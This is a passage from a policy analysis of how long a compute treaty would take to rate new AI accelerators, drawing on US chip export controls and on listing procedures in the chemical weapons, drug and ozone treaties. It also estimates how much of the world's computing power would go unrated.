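Eight months after the rule took effect, a Commerce advisory committee published a 32-page guide to the calculation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The bureau then corrected errors in the rule twice, first in *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) and again in June 2007.

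Leaving out operations on short numbers was reasonable in 2006, because they had inflated the scores of cheap processors. AI later made those operations the most important ones. An accelerator built for 8-bit and 4-bit work can score very low on a 64-bit measure, so the United States needed another formula in 2022.

### The yearly Wassenaar cycle

The partners who agreed to the 2006 formula belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It had 40 members at the time. Its members include Russia but not China.

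Members propose changes to the shared control lists, and an Experts Group discusses them. The plenary of all members normally meets once a year, usually in December, and decides by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. One objection can therefore postpone a change for a year.

Agreed changes to the Wassenaar list do not become law everywhere at the same time. In some countries, such as Israel, the law refers to the latest list, so new entries apply immediately, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Other countries must first amend their own rules, and the European Union has to translate its rules into 24 languages, according to Expertise France.

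The United States has often been slow at this step. A higher computer threshold agreed in December 2009 reached Congress on 7 February 2011, 14 months later, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The December 2018 decisions took 21 months to become American rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). The December 2021 decisions took 14 months, and the December 2022 decisions took ten. These figures cover long lists of goods, and the bureau used separate rules to bring in a few urgent items from 2018 and 2021 sooner.

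Suppose a new kind of chip appears in January and the control list does not cover it. The members could agree on a change in December at the earliest, 11 months later. If the American rule took another four to 21 months, the whole process would take 15 to 32 months. By then Nvidia would have released at least one more generation, perhaps two.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The United States stopped waiting for its partners on 7 October 2022, when the bureau published its first thresholds for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by its bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

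Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a maker could avoid it by selling a chip that met just one. Nvidia cut the A100's data exchange to 400 gigabytes per second, left its speed unchanged and sold it in China as the A800. The public learned of the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after the rule. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, creating the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full 16-bit speed, which was more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

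On 17 October 2023 the bureau released a rule that covered both. The rule gave TPP its name and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its speed of data exchange. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that makers could not avoid the limit by selling more, smaller chips. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it to its data-centre chips immediately.

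Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 in the new rule. Its memory ran at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Fast memory speeds up generating answers with a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for that work than its TPP suggested. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, data exchange speed or a combination of the two.

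| Chip | First public report | Government action | Days between | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 7 November 2022 | 17 October 2023 (rule) | 344 | 0.32 |
| H800 | 21 March 2023 | 17 October 2023 (rule) | 210 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 9 November 2023 | 9 April 2025 (letter) | 517 | 0.15 |

A treaty's unrated period starts at the first production shipment, so these counts don't measure quite the same thing. For the H20, which customers could order from early 2024, a count from shipment would be roughly 14 months.

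Measuring chips can have taken very little of this time. The A800 and H800 already exceeded the 2022 rule's threshold of 4,800, and the bureau restricted them by dropping the rule's other condition. It could have calculated their scores on the day they appeared. The bureau spent the 344 days deciding to change the rule, drafting the new one and settling the many other matters it covered.

The H20 was a harder case because officials had to decide whether to count memory speed, which TPP does not include. The chip's later treatment suggests that politics mattered more than engineering. In July 2025, three months after the letter, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, although the chip had not changed.

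The H20 also shows how a maker could exploit a treaty that counted only TPP. Under such a treaty, a state with an allowance of one million H100-equivalents could install 6.7 million H20s. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored cluster could hold 106 H20s within the TPP limit but only 13 within the limit on total memory, since each chip has 96 gigabytes.

### The H200 rule

The fastest change took 38 days, after the President had already made the decision. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026.

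The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives chips case-by-case review, instead of a presumption that the government will refuse, if their TPP is below 21,000 (1.33 H100-equivalents) and their memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit.

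Officials could write such limits quickly because both chips were already on sale. The rule covers only chips commercially available in the United States when it was published, so nobody had to predict how a new chip would perform. American law also exempted the rule from public comment and from any delay before it took effect.

The rule also caps quantities. Exports of a chip to China, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Because the cap compares each model only with itself, an error in the model's TPP rating doesn't change the number of chips allowed. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it may export up to 50,000, even if the official TPP is wrong by half. In a treaty that added the TPP of H200s to that of Ascend 950s, such an error would affect the total.

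### Testing before export

Before each shipment of these chips leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory speed, data exchange speed and amount of memory in the package are no higher than the exporter declared. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses from the shipment. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since launch, which would reveal some of the firmware updates that could cause problems for a treaty.

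The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. Exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Chips made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States before China, which adds transport time to every order.

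The rule sets no time limit for testing and doesn't estimate how long it takes. The bureau expects about 100 extra licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, but those hours cover only filling in forms. Running a speed test on a chip should take minutes or hours, so transport, sampling and certification probably account for most of the delay. A treaty's rating office would most like to know how long those three steps take together.

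These tests are also easier than a measured rating would be. The laboratory has the maker's figures and checks an upper limit on a familiar chip. It does not have to measure how fast the chip runs on real work. But a result below the declared maximum does not prove that the chip has no faster setting, and under the rule, the laboratory decides how to look for one.

### One government or two rivals

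An American official can make a chip subject to licensing by sending its maker a letter, as happened with the H20. Such a letter could not bind China, which would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that let Washington re-rate Chinese chips on its own authority. The 38 days are therefore best read as the time one government needs to write down a decision it has already made, and they can't be used to estimate how long two governments would need to reach one.

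The United States could also act without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members. In January 2002 it raised its computer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times the 28,000 that the other members kept. The State Department worried about future negotiations, but the arrangement survived. A compute treaty could not work with two ratings for the same chip, because rival states would disagree about each other's totals.

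The United States and China would also want different things from a rating. American companies have wanted their chips to score low enough to export, and American agencies have disagreed about how far to accommodate them. Under a stock limit, each state would gain from low ratings for the chips it owns and high ratings for the other side's. China increasingly relies on Huawei's accelerators and the United States on Nvidia's, so a technical choice such as whether to count memory speed would favour one country.

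Testing would also need a new arrangement. The January 2026 rule excludes any laboratory under Chinese control, and China would presumably want to exclude American ones. The two countries could share a laboratory in a third country, or each could test every chip and compare results, in which case they would need to agree in advance on what to do when the results differed.

A treaty office would have an easier job than the officials of 2000 in one respect. Those officials had to raise their threshold repeatedly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. A treaty with a fixed allowance in H100-equivalents does not need a new limit for each generation of chips, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

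## How long do treaty bodies take to classify something new?

Treaties on chemical weapons, drugs and the ozone layer give some idea of how long rival governments take to agree on a classification. These treaties work from lists of substances, which their members have to extend as chemists make new compounds. An addition goes through four stages: someone proposes it, experts review it, the members decide, and the decision takes effect after a delay.

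### The short route in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules. States must declare certain work with these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can check it. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

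The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two ways to change the text. An amendment to the treaty itself needs a special conference, where a majority of all members must vote in favour and one vote against defeats it. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the chemical lists follow a shorter route:

- Any member may send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
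- The Executive Council, a smaller body of members, has 90 days to recommend that the members adopt or reject it.
- All members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
- If anyone objects, the Conference of all members decides at its next session. It normally meets once a year.
- An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

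Members do not have to ratify the change, as the Director-General reminded them in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). They accepted this procedure when they joined.

Even if everyone agrees, the deadlines add up to 360 days, or about a year, with 90 days for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The 60-day evaluation is not counted separately because, in the one case described below, the Council made its recommendation exactly 90 days after the sponsors submitted their proposal, so the evaluation fell within the Council's 90 days.

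### Adding the Novichok agents

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with one in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the date of the objection as 9 April. The other dates below come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

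| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 16 October to 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council's recommendation | to 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | to 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Negotiation and wait for the Conference | to 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Notification of members | to 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Delay before entry into force | to 7 June 2020 | 180 |

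The whole procedure took 600 days, or almost 20 months. The evaluation took a tenth of that time. Russia objected five days before the deadline. Without that objection, the change could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, eight months sooner.

In November 2018, Russia had proposed five additions of its own to Schedule 1, some of which overlapped with the Western ones. The OPCW's technical staff concluded that the fifth, a group of chemicals that some books describe as Novichoks, did not meet the criteria. Because Russia had submitted all five as a package, the Council rejected them together. Burundi objected to the rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the Western proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference.

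The two sides used part of the wait to negotiate. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Russia suggested merging the proposals at the end of April 2019 and that the Western sponsors refused. On 24 September Russia dropped the disputed fifth group, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which allowed the Conference to adopt both proposals by consensus two months later. The yearly timetable therefore accounts for at most 64 of the 232 days. A Conference held before 24 September would have had no deal to approve, and the approaching session may even have helped to produce one.

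A compute treaty could have the same problem with packages. Huawei presented four planned chips on one day in September 2025. If its government submitted all four for rating together, a dispute about one would delay the other three, so the rating office should be able to rate each chip separately. Separate decisions would not stop a state from delaying a rival's chip until its own received the rating it wanted. Russia's objection had much the same effect, whatever its motive, because the Western proposal could not pass until the Conference had considered both proposals.

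The OPCW can arrange meetings quickly when members want them. At the end of March 2018, Russia asked for an extra Council session on the Salisbury attack, and the Council met on 4 April. Britain asked for another on 12 April, and the Council met six days later. The Council also held regular sessions in March, July and October 2019, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. If a treaty let such a council settle objections, they would not have to wait for the annual meeting, though the council would still need enough votes.

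### The years before the proposal

Most of the delay in listing the Novichoks came before October 2018. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, but kept them out of the negotiations on the original lists for fear of exposing intelligence sources and showing other states what to make. A former Soviet chemist later published structures for the agents. The OPCW's scientific advisers had no way to confirm these structures when they looked into the subject in 2011, and Kelle notes that the published structures contradicted one another.

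Even after the attack, seven months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the lists on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. But only a member state can start the procedure, which Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the states asking for a draft did not fully appreciate. A rating office could avoid such a delay if it had the power to open a file when a maker publishes a chip's specifications, without waiting for a government to ask.

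The members could also wait safely because the convention already banned Novichoks as weapons. It prohibits chemicals based on their intended use, whether or not they are listed. Listing added duties to declare the agents and accept inspections. A compute treaty's rules for unrated chips would determine whether it had similar protection.

The new entries define two families of Novichoks by their chemical structure, including variants that may never have been made. Similarly, the TPP formula can give a value to a chip that did not exist when the formula was written. But a third entry covers only one Novichok, and Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that someone could make close relatives of it that the list would miss. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the lists.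 According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several of the chemicals that members had just added. The TPP formula has the same weakness, as the H20 showed.

The Novichok decision was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. One case is not enough to establish how long a typical change takes, and this one involved an attempted murder that one member blamed on another. A routine addition might go through in the minimum 360 days. It probably could not go much faster unless the members used their power to shorten the last 180 days.

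### Listing a new drug

The UN drug conventions provide more cases, because their members add substances almost every year. The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975) covers mainly opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) covers many other drugs, including synthetic cannabinoids.

Under both conventions, a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A WHO expert committee, which meets each October, reviews the evidence on dependence and harm. The following March, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, votes on the committee's recommendations. The Secretary-General then notifies all governments. A listing under the 1961 convention binds each state on the day it receives the notice, while one under the 1971 convention takes full effect 180 days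 after the notice is sent.

In 2026 the Commission listed three new psychoactive substances (NPS) under the two treaties. It added two nitazenes, a group of strong synthetic opioids, to the 1961 convention and a synthetic cannabinoid called MDMB-FUBINACA to the 1971 one. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had announced by 18 August 2025 that the committee would review all three. The committee met from 20 to 22 October, and WHO sent its recommendations to the Secretary-General on 27 November, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026). The Commission had voted by 12 March 2026.

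On 29 May, the Secretary-General informed governments of the decisions, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). The nitazenes came under control that day, about nine months after the August announcement, and MDMB-FUBINACA followed on 25 November, after about 15 months. The science, the votes and the notification date were the same for all three substances, so the six-month difference comes entirely from a clause in the 1971 convention.

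For the nitazenes, sending the message took 11 weeks after the vote, more than a quarter of the nine-month process. The corresponding step for the Novichoks took 13 days. Neither drug convention sets a deadline for sending the message. A compute treaty could require the office to publish a rating within a day or two of the decision.

The process takes much longer when measured from the drugs' first appearance. UNODC received its first report of one of the nitazenes, N-desethyl etonitazene, in 2021. By the time it came under control, laboratories had identified it in ten countries and in blood samples from two people who had died. It came under control between four years five months and five years five months after the first report, depending on when in 2021 that report arrived. At least three and a half of those years passed before the August 2025 announcement.

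MDMB-FUBINACA took even longer, but the delay is easier to defend. Laboratories first reported it in 2015, and it remained rare for years. UNODC counted five detections in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The 1971 convention requires WHO to find evidence that people are abusing a substance, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health problem. For many drugs that evidence accumulates only as people take them, so a review in 2016 might have found too little harm to justify control.

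### More drugs than decisions

UNODC's warning system had recorded 1,444 new psychoactive substances by March 2026, according to *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (UNODC, 2026). A year earlier the total had just passed 1,300, according to *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session* (UNODC, 2025). The system therefore recorded roughly 140 more substances in the year the Commission listed three.

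That ratio makes the system look worse than it is, because many new drugs appear briefly or in few places, and WHO deliberately chooses the most harmful, common and persistent ones. But in March 2025 member states expressed interest in more scientific reviews of dangerous synthetic drugs, according to WHO. The committee's agenda for October 2026 included five new substances for full review, according to UNODC.

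A rating office would have less freedom than the Commission to choose its cases. It could ignore a chip that sells in tiny numbers, but it would have to rate every model that adds noticeably to a state's total. At the rough estimate of 10 to 15 new accelerators a year, that would mean more decisions than the Commission made in 2025 (six) or 2026 (three). An office that rated six models a year while 12 new ones arrived would have a backlog of 18 after three years. The number of open files would keep growing at that rate, however quickly the office handled each case after starting it.

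Under the 1971 drug convention, WHO's findings are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", while the Commission may weigh economic, social and legal factors when it decides. A compute treaty could give its technical office the same authority to determine a chip's operations per second, which would leave governments less to argue about.

Under the 1961 drug convention, a listing also stays in force during an appeal. A state that disagrees with the listing has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection stopped the Novichok listing until the Conference met. Applying the drug rule to ratings would save more time, but each state would have to accept that a rating it considered wrong might count against it for months.

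The 1971 convention lets a state declare, in exceptional circumstances, that it cannot apply all the controls on a new drug, provided it applies a minimum set. Copying this exemption would be a mistake, because it would leave the parties using different ratings for the same chip model.

### Adjustments and amendments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Of the three systems, it is the most like a stock limit on computing power, because it has to add up different products in a common unit. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from one tonne of it with that from one tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. Halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers, has a value of 10, so a country that uses five tonnes of it uses up as much of its limit as it would with 50 tonnes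 of CFC-11. CFC-11 is the reference for this system, as the H100 is for H100-equivalents.

Members can change these values, and tighten the limits on chemicals already under control, by a decision called an adjustment. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. The Protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the yearly meeting of the members. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment under Article 2 by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN sends out the text.

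In September 2007 the members used an adjustment to phase out HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, about ten years earlier than planned. The six-month rule required the proposals to be in circulation by March, and the adjustment took effect about 14 months later, on 14 May 2008.

Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2009, Mauritius and Micronesia proposed limits on HFCs, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The members adopted an amendment with these limits in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it by then. China accepted it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in October 2022, six years after it was adopted.

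An adjustment can be binding without ratification because, when members ratified the Protocol, they accepted both limits on certain chemicals and a procedure for changing those limits. An amendment creates obligations they have not yet accepted, so each government takes it through its own approval process, often including a vote in parliament.

A compute treaty should therefore put new chip models under its adjustable part from the start. If it listed the chips it covered by name and required an amendment to add more, as the Protocol does with chemicals, each Nvidia generation could wait years for ratification. If it covered every accelerator above some level of performance and left the ratings to an annex, a new model would need only a new line in the annex. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already added whole families of chemicals this way, without ratification.

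### The totals beside a yearly chip release

Each period in the table runs from the first formal step, or the first public sign that an official review was coming, to the day the change took effect. For the Montreal adjustment, the period starts in the last month in which the secretariat could have circulated the proposals.

| Procedure and case | Dates | Total in months | Compared with a 12-month cycle | Longest stage |
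|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug convention: N-desethyl etonitazene | August 2025 to May 2026 | 9 | 3 months shorter | Review and wait for the vote, about equal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, no objection | Calculated from its deadlines | 12 | Equal | Delay before entry into force |
| Montreal adjustment: HCFCs | March 2007 to May 2008 | 14 | 2 months longer | Delay before entry into force |
| 1971 drug convention: MDMB-FUBINACA | August 2025 to November 2026 | 15 | 3 months longer | Delay before entry into force |
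| Chemical Weapons Convention, with objections: Novichoks | October 2018 to June 2020 | 20 | 8 months longer | Decision |
| Montreal amendment: HFCs | 2009 to January 2019 | More than 108 | At least 9 cycles | Decision |

Most of the time in the table goes into reaching a decision or waiting for it to take effect. Technical review is not clearly the longest stage in any row. For the Novichoks and both drugs, more time passed before the file opened than in all the stages the table covers. American officials took eight years to replace the MTOPS formula, and most of that time also passed before they began a formal assessment.

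The delay before entry into force is probably the easiest one for a compute treaty to cut. States use those months to change their laws, license laboratories or prepare declarations. A new chip rating would require little of this, since officials would only multiply the number of registered chips by a new value. A state close to its limit might still need time to shut down or export some chips, but the treaty could allow for that separately and let the rating take effect at once.

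Yearly meetings add a wait that more staff can't remove. If files become ready at an even rate through the year, the average file waits six months for the next meeting, and one that just misses a meeting waits twelve. With meetings every three months, the average wait falls to a month and a half. Notice rules add further delay. Under the Montreal Protocol, even a perfectly timed adjustment normally takes at least a year, with six months in circulation before the meeting and at least six more before it takes effect.

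In the drug system, a substance goes through two annual meetings, one after the other. If the evidence is complete in September, the substance can go to the committee in October and the Commission in March. If the evidence arrives in November, the substance waits 11 months for the committee and another five for the Commission. At the 2026 pace, control under the 1961 convention would then begin about 18 months after the evidence was ready.

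For chips, the date of the meeting would also favour some makers over others. Suppose members met each November and the office needed 60 days to evaluate a file. Nvidia usually announces its chips in March, so the files would be ready in May and wait six months for the meeting. Files for chips that Huawei announced in September would be ready in November. They might be just in time for the meeting, or miss it by a few days and have to wait a year for the next one. Governments would soon notice, and makers might start timing their announcements to suit the meeting.

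Chip ratings should avoid much of the scientific delay in these cases. WHO has to gather evidence from laboratories, hospitals and post-mortems about a drug whose makers hide, and the OPCW's advisers could not confirm what a Novichok was. Nvidia and Huawei want to sell their chips, so they publish the speeds, and for some chips the data sheet is enough to compute a rating on the day of the announcement. Ratings based on measured performance would bring back some of the scientific argument.

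Rating accelerators could be politically harder than listing drugs. Few governments gain anything when a nitazene stays off the list, so most have little reason to oppose adding it. An accelerator's rating, however, changes how much computing power a state may own. The Novichok case is probably a better guide to the politics because it set Russia against the United States and its allies, although even that dispute concerned chemicals that neither side admitted wanting to use.

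## How long could a new chip run unrated, and how much computing power would that be?

Changes that did not require ratification took between 9 and 20 months under the drug, chemical and ozone treaties. Some makers announce an accelerator 17 months before they ship it and others only 4 to 6, so the same procedure can finish before one chip ships but long after another does.

The unrated period depends on the office's head start, which is the time from the opening of the file to the chip's first production shipment:

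unrated period = procedure length − head start (or zero, if the head start is longer)

If the file opens when a chip is announced, the head start is the time between the announcement and first shipment; if it opens at first shipment, there is no head start. The table gives the unrated period in months for three chips. The 12-month figure is the time the Chemical Weapons Convention needs when there is no objection, and the 20-month figure is the time it took to add the Novichoks. None of the treaties examined has worked as fast as the three- and six-month procedures.

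| Chip and head start | 3-month procedure | 6-month procedure | 12-month procedure | 20-month procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, file opened at announcement (17 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ascend 960DT, file opened at first figures (16–18 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Ascend 950PR, file opened at announcement (4–6 months) | 0 | 0–2 | 6–8 | 14–16 |
| Any chip, file opened at first shipment (none) | 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

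With a 12-month procedure opened at announcement, only the 950PR would have gone unrated, because Huawei gave so little notice of it.

The 960DT's row assumes the office kept the file it had opened for the 960. If it treated the 960DT as a new model and opened a second file in September 2026, its head start would shrink to four to six months. A 12-month procedure would then leave the chip unrated for six to eight months, like the 950PR.

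With an unrated period of 20 months, two generations could lack ratings at once. If a maker shipped a new generation every January, the two newest would both be unrated from January to August.

### How many chips would be waiting?

At 12 new models a year, a 20-month procedure would keep 20 files open, as long as the office finished files as fast as they arrived. Some of those files would be for chips that nobody can buy yet. To count only the chips already on sale, the same calculation works with the average unrated period:

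unrated models on sale = new models per year × average unrated period in years

Suppose half of the 12 models go on sale five months after they are announced, roughly like the 950PR, and half go on sale after 17 months, like Rubin. If a 12-month rating procedure starts at the announcement, the first half are on sale unrated for seven months and the second half are rated before they go on sale. The average is 3.5 months, so three or four unrated models would be on sale at any time. If the office waited for production chips before starting, there would be 12. With a 20-month procedure, there would be nine if the office started at the announcement and 20 if it waited for production chips.

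A new treaty would also start with a backlog, because the accelerators already in use need ratings too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has sales and price data for 24 models sold between 2023 and 2025. If an office could rate 12 models a year and 12 new ones arrived each year, the backlog would stay at 24. If the office rated models in the order they arrived, it would not reach a newly announced chip for two years. With the same number of arrivals, an office that could rate 18 a year would need four years to clear the backlog.

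Computed ratings would avoid most of this, since Epoch AI has already calculated the TPP of all 24 models from the makers' specification sheets. With measured ratings, the office would have to choose between testing the old models, which make up the whole stock on the treaty's first day, and the new ones, which owners are adding fastest.

### How fast does the stock grow?

A count of unrated models doesn't show how much computing power they hold. That depends on how much of the world's stock is recent. If the installed stock doubles every T months, then L months ago it was 2^(−L/T) times its present size. Everything that has shipped since then makes up the rest:

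share shipped in the last L months = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

With L equal to T, for example, the share is exactly half.

Epoch AI has published several estimates of T. In an older one, which covers only Nvidia, it found that total computing power had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. In January 2026, it fitted a trend to quarterly sales by all the large makers since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, which is a doubling time of seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight.

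Growth has slowed since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. The January estimate was higher partly because it included 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply and, by Epoch AI's count, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI also found that the cumulative computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a doubling time of 8.7 months.

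Nine months is therefore the best current value, and Nvidia's forecast gives some reason to expect it to last another year. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation. If the forecast and this trend both hold, the computing power Nvidia sells will grow by a factor of about 2.5 that year.

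| Time since shipment | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 9 months | Doubling in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% | 34% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 months | 86% | 79% | 75% |
| 24 months | 91% | 84% | 81% |

The 2.6-fold growth provides a check on the 12-month row that doesn't assume a steady doubling. If the stock grew 2.6 times in a year, 62% of it was less than a year old at the end, close to the 60% in the table. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2025. Multiplying by 2.6 gives a total of about 33 million a year later, so makers shipped roughly 20 million in between.

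Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent by the number of dense 8-bit operations per second, not by TPP. For most chips the two definitions agree, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the bit length halves. But Blackwell Ultra counts as 2.5 H100s on Epoch AI's scale and 3.8 by its 4-bit TPP.

The estimates also cover chips sold, while a treaty's stock limit would cover chips in operation. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers got their Rubin systems working in about a month. If every chip took a month to install, the 12-month share would fall from 60% to 57%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. If owners scrapped every chip after four years, the share would rise from 60% to 62%.

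### Why the true share is lower

The table gives an upper bound on the share of the world's stock that would be unrated, because it counts every chip shipped in the last L months as a new model. Makers keep selling older models that already have ratings.

Epoch AI's January 2026 data break down sales by model and quarter, so new models can be separated from old ones. The next table does this for 30 September 2025, the end of the last quarter with complete data. It assumes the office opened each file at first shipment. The middle column covers everything shipped during the period, and the right-hand column covers only models that first shipped in it.

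| Procedure length | All chips shipped in the period | New models only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% of stock | 1% of stock |
| 6 months | 42% | 13% |
| 12 months | 70% | 37% |
| 18 months | 85% | 48% |

The middle column is higher than the nine-month column of the previous table because the stock more than tripled in the year to September 2025. In the 12-month row, the new models are Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, Google's TPU v7 and three AMD chips. Together they made up 6.1 million of the 16.5 million H100-equivalents in the stock. In the same year, Google took delivery of 1.8 million H100-equivalents of its older TPU v6e, and Nvidia sold 1.4 million H100-equivalents of H100s and H200s. Those models would have had ratings by September 2025.

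The 1% figure for a three-month procedure is low partly because no major Nvidia chip happened to begin shipping in that quarter. At the end of December 2024, when Blackwell had just arrived, the same procedure would have left 7% of the stock unrated.

These percentages are approximate because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales of a model typically span a factor of two. They also depend on how chips are converted to H100 equivalents. If Blackwell Ultra were counted as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5, the unrated share would be 18% for a six-month procedure and 40% for a 12-month one.

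By mid-2026, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra made up about 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's figures. An office that took 20 months from first shipment to rate a chip would not have rated the original Blackwell until that summer, and Blackwell Ultra would still have been unrated. About half the world's AI computing power would have had no rating, compared with an upper bound of 79%.

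Officials can assign unrated chips an estimated value instead of counting them as zero. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google had moved to faster chips. An official who gave each TPU the previous quarter's average value would have recorded 1.65 million H100-equivalents and missed the other 350,000.

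### Rubin's first quarter

Rubin made up about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the first quarter that Nvidia recorded any revenue from the chip. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recorded none by the end of July 2026. In the three months to 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported for its data-centre business.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment as well as computing. Computing made up $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion total in the first three quarters of the previous fiscal year, according to Epoch AI. If the proportion was the same in 2026 and the whole $20 billion was for computing, Rubin's share of computing revenue would be 22%. But Nvidia gave the $20 billion figure for the Rubin "platform", which probably includes some networking too, so Rubin's 19% share of all data-centre revenue is the fairer comparison.

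By performance, Rubin's share should be larger, because a newer chip usually delivers more for the same money. If a dollar spent on Rubin buys k times as much TPP as a dollar spent on Nvidia's other data-centre products, then:

Rubin's share by performance = 20k / (20k + 87.6)

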